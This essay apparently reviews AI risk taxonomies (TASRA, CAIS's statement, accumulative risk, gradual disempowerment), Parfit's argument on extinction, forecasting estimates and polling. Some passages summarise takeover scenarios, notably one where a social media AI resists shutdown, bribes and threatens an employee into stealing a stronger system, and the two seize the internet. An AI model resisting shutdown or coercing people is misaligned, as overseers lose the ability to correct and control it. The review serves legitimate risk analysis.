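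The same difficulty applies to every company whose leader signed the CAIS statement. These leaders declared publicly that AI poses a risk of extinction, so they could hardly claim after an accident that they had expected no substantial risk. Type 4 would then include both the most careful developer and the most reckless, if both had foreseen the danger.

The five questions do not sort harms by size, beyond the initial condition that the harm is societal. The flash crash, which lasted about 36 minutes, belongs to the same type as the production web, which could end in extinction. A plague could be Type 2 if it came from an accidental release, Type 5 if a cult made it with AI, or Type 6 if an army did. The classification helps a government decide whose behaviour to change, but not which danger to deal with first.

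### Does the tree cover everything?

The taxonomy is logically exhaustive because every question has only two answers, and each answer leads either to another question or to a type of risk. But words such as "major", "substantial" and "primarily" leave room for disagreement, so two people can classify the same event differently without either making a logical error.

The taxonomy's completeness also depends on Type 1, which Critch and Russell describe as a "hedge" in case the other five types leave something out, because those five all assume identifiable creators whose intentions one can ask about. Type 1 is therefore both a theory about how harm arises from interacting systems and a category for cases that don't fit elsewhere. The production web illustrates the theory, but it doesn't show that everything in the category works similarly.

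A more serious omission is that *TASRA* has no category for AI systems that pursue their own aims, whereas CAIS makes rogue AIs one of its four categories. A company's model that deceived its overseers and escaped would be Type 3 if the company hadn't foreseen a substantial risk and Type 4 if it had. Critch and Russell do discuss deception and self-preservation under Type 3. They also explain that most research on societal-scale risks had concentrated on a single misaligned system, and they wanted to broaden the subject. Leaving out this category makes sense for assigning responsibility, since a court can punish a company but not its software. It is less helpful to an engineer, who needs to know whether a system is pursuing a badly chosen goal or resisting correction.

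Critch later helped to write a taxonomy that does include this branch, *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025). It covers only events that kill all or almost all humans. It sorts them first by whether anyone intended to kill, and if so, by whether that was a state, another institution, individuals or an AI system. In the paper's story about the last possibility, a social media AI tries to avoid being switched off. It bribes and frightens an employee of another company into stealing a more capable system, and the two systems take over the internet. *TASRA* would classify that story by what the companies had expected. Critch and Tsimerman also point out that *TASRA* doesn't explicitly consider the killing of everyone.

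### How other researchers have used it

In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents, including *TASRA*. Their database, hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records whether the source presents each risk as caused by humans or AI, as intentional or unintentional, and as arising before or after a system's release. They attributed 38% of the risks to humans and 42% to AI, and put the rest under "other", which includes harm from the interaction of the two.

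This scheme can identify an AI system as the cause of harm, which Critch and Russell's can't, but it doesn't distinguish between one responsible institution and many. Slattery and colleagues coded risks in *TASRA* as caused by humans or by AI, but none as "other", even though one of that paper's risk types is about interaction. They developed their scheme from Yampolskiy's, which Critch and Russell had criticised for assuming a unified intention. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that choosing between human and AI causes is a simplification, since many risks come from both.

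The database has a separate category for risks from several AI systems interacting, but only 7% of the documents covered it. The idea has some support among the 272 experts surveyed in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). One suspected that people would "lose track/control" of millions of AI agents whose combined behaviour nobody had foreseen or intended, a scenario close to the production web. Another comment described such interactions as a catalyst for other risks rather than a separate risk. On that view, Type 1 could aggravate the other five types.

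Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, criticize Critch and Russell for listing "security breaches" as a harm, when a breach is something that may cause harm. The phrase doesn't appear in Critch and Russell's own discussion and seems to come from the NIST chart they reprinted, so the criticism applies more to the vocabulary they borrowed than to the tree.

Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, point out a more basic limitation of *TASRA*, which they describe as "focusing on relevant stakeholders rather than categories of risks". Their review of 86 academic documents produced 13 categories, including democracy, discrimination, the environment, warfare and loss of control. An election official could go straight to the democracy category, but would have to search all six of Critch and Russell's types, because an election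 could be damaged by a company, a criminal or a government using AI, or by many AI systems interacting without a plan.

Uuk and colleagues also list 50 sources of systemic risk. They include unclear attribution of responsibility as a source, while Critch and Russell treat it as a type of risk. The official could use both approaches, starting with "democracy" and then using the tree to ask whose conduct needs to change.

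## Do extinction and lesser catastrophes belong under one name?

Critch and Russell's tree can put a stock-market crash and the end of humanity on the same branch. This grouping seems justified only if lesser harms can help cause extinction, and Critch and Russell think they can. They describe racism, misinformation, election interference and other forms of injustice as "risk factors" for humanity's ability to survive. A risk factor is not itself the disaster but makes it more likely, as high blood pressure does a stroke. For example, a country whose citizens no longer believe its health officials will find it harder to contain an engineered plague. Someone who wants to prevent extinction would then have a reason to care about lesser harms too, and a name for both would be useful.

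Critch and Russell mention this connection only briefly and don't estimate how strong it is. Almost any social problem weakens a society a little, so the argument needs an explanation of how ordinary harms could add up to a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.

### Catastrophe by accumulation

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) offers such an account by distinguishing "decisive" from "accumulative" existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and usually has one cause, a superintelligent system. Kasirzadeh's example is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which a machine told to make as many paperclips as possible kills everyone, because people might switch it off and because their bodies contain useful material. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until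 one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake videos and personalised propaganda have ruined public debate, and governments constantly monitor their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots break out. People have learned to distrust what they see and hear, which makes it harder to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

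Kasirzadeh wants researchers to stop treating social and existential risks as separate subjects. She cites a CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton said that his worries differed from Timnit Gebru's, which he considered less "existentially serious". In the 2040 scenario, the kinds of harm Gebru warns about are a major cause of the kind of catastrophe Hinton fears.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity survived. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic showed that a local shock can spread worldwide, but not that the damage would be permanent, since most of what it disrupted recovered. Her scenario ends with a possible irreversible collapse, and she doesn't explain how the last survivors would die. Accumulation therefore connects social harms to global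 catastrophe more convincingly than to extinction.

She also considers the objection that nobody could track or predict so many interacting harms. She answers that the world really is this complicated, so governments should look for early warning signs and researchers should simulate how failures spread. That may be right, but until they can do this, it's hard to say which social harms could contribute to a collapse.

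Using one name for both dangers needn't mean giving them the same remedy. Kasirzadeh thinks they are connected but recommends different institutions for each. For decisive risks, she wants central control of advanced AI, similar to the international system for limiting nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of regulators who each watch one part of society and share what they find.

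### Losing control without a collapse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route to catastrophe that doesn't require anything to break down. Its co-authors include David Krueger, who had proposed the one-sentence format for the CAIS statement.

"Gradual Disempowerment" begins with the question of why economies, governments and cultures serve human interests as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy. The other part, which is easier to overlook, is that these institutions can't function without human work. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Most consumers have money to spend because somebody needs their labour.

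If AI can do nearly all work better and more cheaply, wages will shrink, and most people will lose influence as customers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies will have less reason to listen to its citizens. Voters might try to use the state to protect their jobs, but the companies can spend their growing wealth on changing policy and public opinion. So when people lose influence in one part of society, it becomes harder for them to keep it in others.

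In the milder outcome Kulveit and colleagues describe, people live comfortably but no longer decide much, and most economic activity serves purposes unrelated to them. In the more extreme one, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many can't afford necessities. Humanity could die out this way even if no AI system set out to kill anyone. The scenario resembles Critch and Russell's production web, but it involves governments and culture as well as companies.

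In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critic objects that even if wages disappeared, the income from AI would go to the owners of capital, who are human, and governments could tax it. The result might be terribly unequal, but humanity would not have lost control if a few very rich people ran the world. The critic also asks why the few dozen people in charge of the leading states and AI companies would keep competing until they lost everything if truthful AI advisers were warning them. On this view, gradual disempowerment is convincing only if AI is misaligned or a small group of humans takes power. The critic guesses that disempowerment of everyone without misalignment is a tenth as likely as either of those dangers, and adds that a slow process would leave time to respond.

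A commenter replied in *Also very rough response* that this depends on what "aligned" means. If it means that a system does what its developer wants and approves of, gradual disempowerment can happen without misalignment. If it means that AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection, solving alignment would prevent the problem, but hardly any developer promises that much. The disagreement is about whether obedient AI would be enough to keep competition among its owners from ending in disaster. The critic's point that there are few owners is a good reason to think it might be, at least while they remain few.

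Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, that both papers describe hardly any resistance. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group describe feedback that makes each problem worse, but neglect feedback that would slow it down. For example, English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also doubts that the United States, China and the European Union, with their different institutions, would all follow the same path to disempowerment.

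These are fair criticisms of the idea that the decline would be smooth, but they are only somewhat reassuring. Jedlička concedes that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and expects resistance to AI to bring serious social conflict, which could itself become a danger.

### Why losing everyone may be different

The case for separate names starts from the fact that extinction leaves no one to learn from it and do better, as survivors of a war or a plague can. When the CAIS statement came out, one commenter on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, complained that it didn't acknowledge this distinction. The commenter held that nuclear war could not cause extinction, so it didn't belong alongside AI, and that engineered pandemics might one day be able to cause it but were less urgent.

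The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for treating extinction as a special case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that the difference between the two wars was very much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, though he thought most people would see it the other way round. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth could remain habitable for perhaps another billion. If 1% survived, they could rebuild, and nearly all of human history might still lie ahead, but extinction would prevent this.

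One reply is that nobody suffers from not being born. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that we have a duty to make people happy but no duty to create happy people. On this view, the war that kills everyone is still worse than the war that kills 99%, because 1% of today's population is about 80 million more deaths, but the absence of later generations isn't an additional loss to anyone.

Parfit raised a difficulty for this kind of view. Large decisions, such as which fuels to burn, affect who meets whom and therefore who is born. If an act is bad only when it makes some particular person worse off, then leaving a ruined planet to people in 300 years wrongs none of them, since other choices would have produced different people. Few readers want to accept that conclusion. But one can hold that we owe a decent planet to whoever lives on it without agreeing that it's bad if nobody does. The reply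 to Parfit's argument about extinction therefore still works, though in a more complicated form.

Suppose one danger has a 1% chance of killing all 8 billion people alive today, and another has a 10% chance of killing 800 million of them. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives 80 million expected deaths in both cases. Someone who cares only about how many present people die should consider the two dangers equally bad.

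Now suppose that 100 million people will be born every year for the next thousand years if humanity survives. Extinction would then take away another 100 billion lives, so the expected loss from the first danger becomes 1% of 108 billion, or 1.08 billion lives. The expected loss from the second stays at 80 million if the survivors recover fully, which makes the extinction risk 13.5 times as bad. This result depends heavily on how much future people count. If each counts for a hundredth as much as a living person, the totals are nearly equal, at 90 million and 80 million.

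It also depends on whether the survivors recover. If the deaths of 800 million people had a one-in-ten chance of eventually leading to extinction, the second danger would carry a 1% risk of losing the whole future, the same as the first. Even a one-in-a-hundred chance would add 100 million expected lives lost, more than the 80 million expected deaths from the disaster itself. Parfit's argument can therefore support Critch and Russell's interest in lesser harms if those harms are likely enough to lead to something permanent, but nobody has a reliable figure for that likelihood.

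### How the three dangers compare

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 compared the risks from AI, nuclear war and disease. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on these and related subjects and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about the near future. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, about 800 million people today, and extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000.

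According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of extinction. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. The superforecasters' median estimates for particular dangers were lower:

| Danger | Catastrophe by 2100 | Extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
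| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |

The figures for pathogens are harder to compare with the others because the Forecasting Research Institute asked about pathogens in a separate survey rather than in the main tournament, for fear of spreading dangerous information.

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing their extinction estimates by their catastrophe estimates suggests that roughly one AI catastrophe in six would kill nearly everyone, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 54. (These ratios are rough, because the two sets of medians may come from different people.) The experts gave much higher figures, with 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction from AI, and 8% and 0.55% from nuclear war. The pattern was similar, with about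 one AI catastrophe in four ending in extinction, compared with one nuclear catastrophe in 15. Neither group agreed with the forum commenter that nuclear war couldn't cause extinction. But both thought a catastrophe from AI was far more likely to end in extinction, and a name that covers both dangers hides this difference.

Participants who worried more about AI tended to worry more about nuclear weapons and disease too. Their priorities also depended on more than probability. Both groups gave AI the largest share of an additional $10,000 for reducing existential risk. But when the superforecasters were asked at the end of the tournament to divide $50 billion in a world that had spent nothing on reducing that risk, they put nuclear war first. They apparently thought AI was the more neglected danger in 2022, which is a reason to prioritize it even if nuclear war is more likely.

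The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its participants underestimated how fast AI would improve. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the Forecasting Research Institute's review of the 38 questions with known answers, describes AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 as an especially large surprise. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. In a separate survey, the superforecasters had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, but at 1% if AI reached roughly human level or transformed the world by 2070. Since AI has improved faster than they expected, their tournament figure of 0.38% looks too low by their own reasoning. But the people who did best on the short-term questions had no distinctive view of the long-term risks, so the results don't show whose estimate of extinction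 to trust.

Later estimates are harder to compare. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) used a much lower threshold, more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years, and gave a 23% chance of this from war and 22% from a natural pandemic. Its categories deliberately overlap, so a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The CAIS statement's three dangers could combine in the same way, which is an argument for keeping them in one class.

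By 2026, public discussion had mostly settled on "p(doom)", a person's estimate of the probability that AI brings about doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" for extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control. Roman Yampolskiy has put his figure at 99.99% and Yann LeCun calls doom "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", but they may not be estimating the same thing. In February 2026, 59 people at a summit on existential security gave a median estimate of 25% for "extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. That figure also combines two outcomes, and the respondents attended because they already took the danger seriously.

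Some of the uncertainty would remain even with perfect definitions. *Extinction of the human species*, a review from the University of Cambridge, points out that any cause of human extinction would have to be historically very rare or unprecedented, so forecasters have little past experience to work from.

### How the public took the comparison

Three days after CAIS published its statement, the research organisation Rethink Priorities began polling Americans about it. It weighted the answers of 2,407 adults to match the US population and estimated that 59% agreed with the statement, 26% disagreed and 12% were neutral. Even so, 68% worried about AI in their daily lives "only a little bit" or not at all.

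The survey also asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. The average answer was 26%, the median was 15% and the most common was about 1%. Such estimates depend heavily on how the question is asked. In April, Rethink Priorities had asked people to choose from verbal options instead of giving a percentage, and estimated that 66% of the public considered extinction from AI "not at all likely". The organisers of the forecasting tournament found an even larger effect in their own survey of the public, where estimates of extinction risk fell roughly a millionfold when they asked for odds instead of percentages.

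*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports a survey in which Rethink Priorities asked a new sample whether they agreed with the statement, and why. Of the 31.2% who disagreed, 36% said that other things were more important, and many of them named climate change, which the statement leaves out. Some 23.4% denied that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it dangerous in other ways, and 21.6% said it wasn't a threat yet. Some people gave more than one reason. As a share of the whole sample, only about 7% rejected the statement because they didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and about 11% because they had other priorities.

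Many of the objections were to the comparison. "It's not nuclear war bad," one person wrote. Rethink Priorities noted that people could take the sentence to mean that AI is as important as pandemics and nuclear war, that it belongs in roughly the same class, or merely that it should be one of many risks the world works on. Someone who rejected the first claim might still have accepted the other two. The comparison may have reduced support for the statement, but without it readers might have thought that CAIS was talking about something like job losses.

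Job losses move people most. In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes. They repeatedly showed people four messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Jobs and children ranked highest, weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. In a separate survey that June, about 10,000 people in five countries ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Americans who rejected the CAIS statement had given similar rankings two years earlier.

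The message test measured only how compelling people found each warning relative to the others. Respondents had to pick a least compelling message every time, so a warning of extinction could rank last and still persuade some of them.
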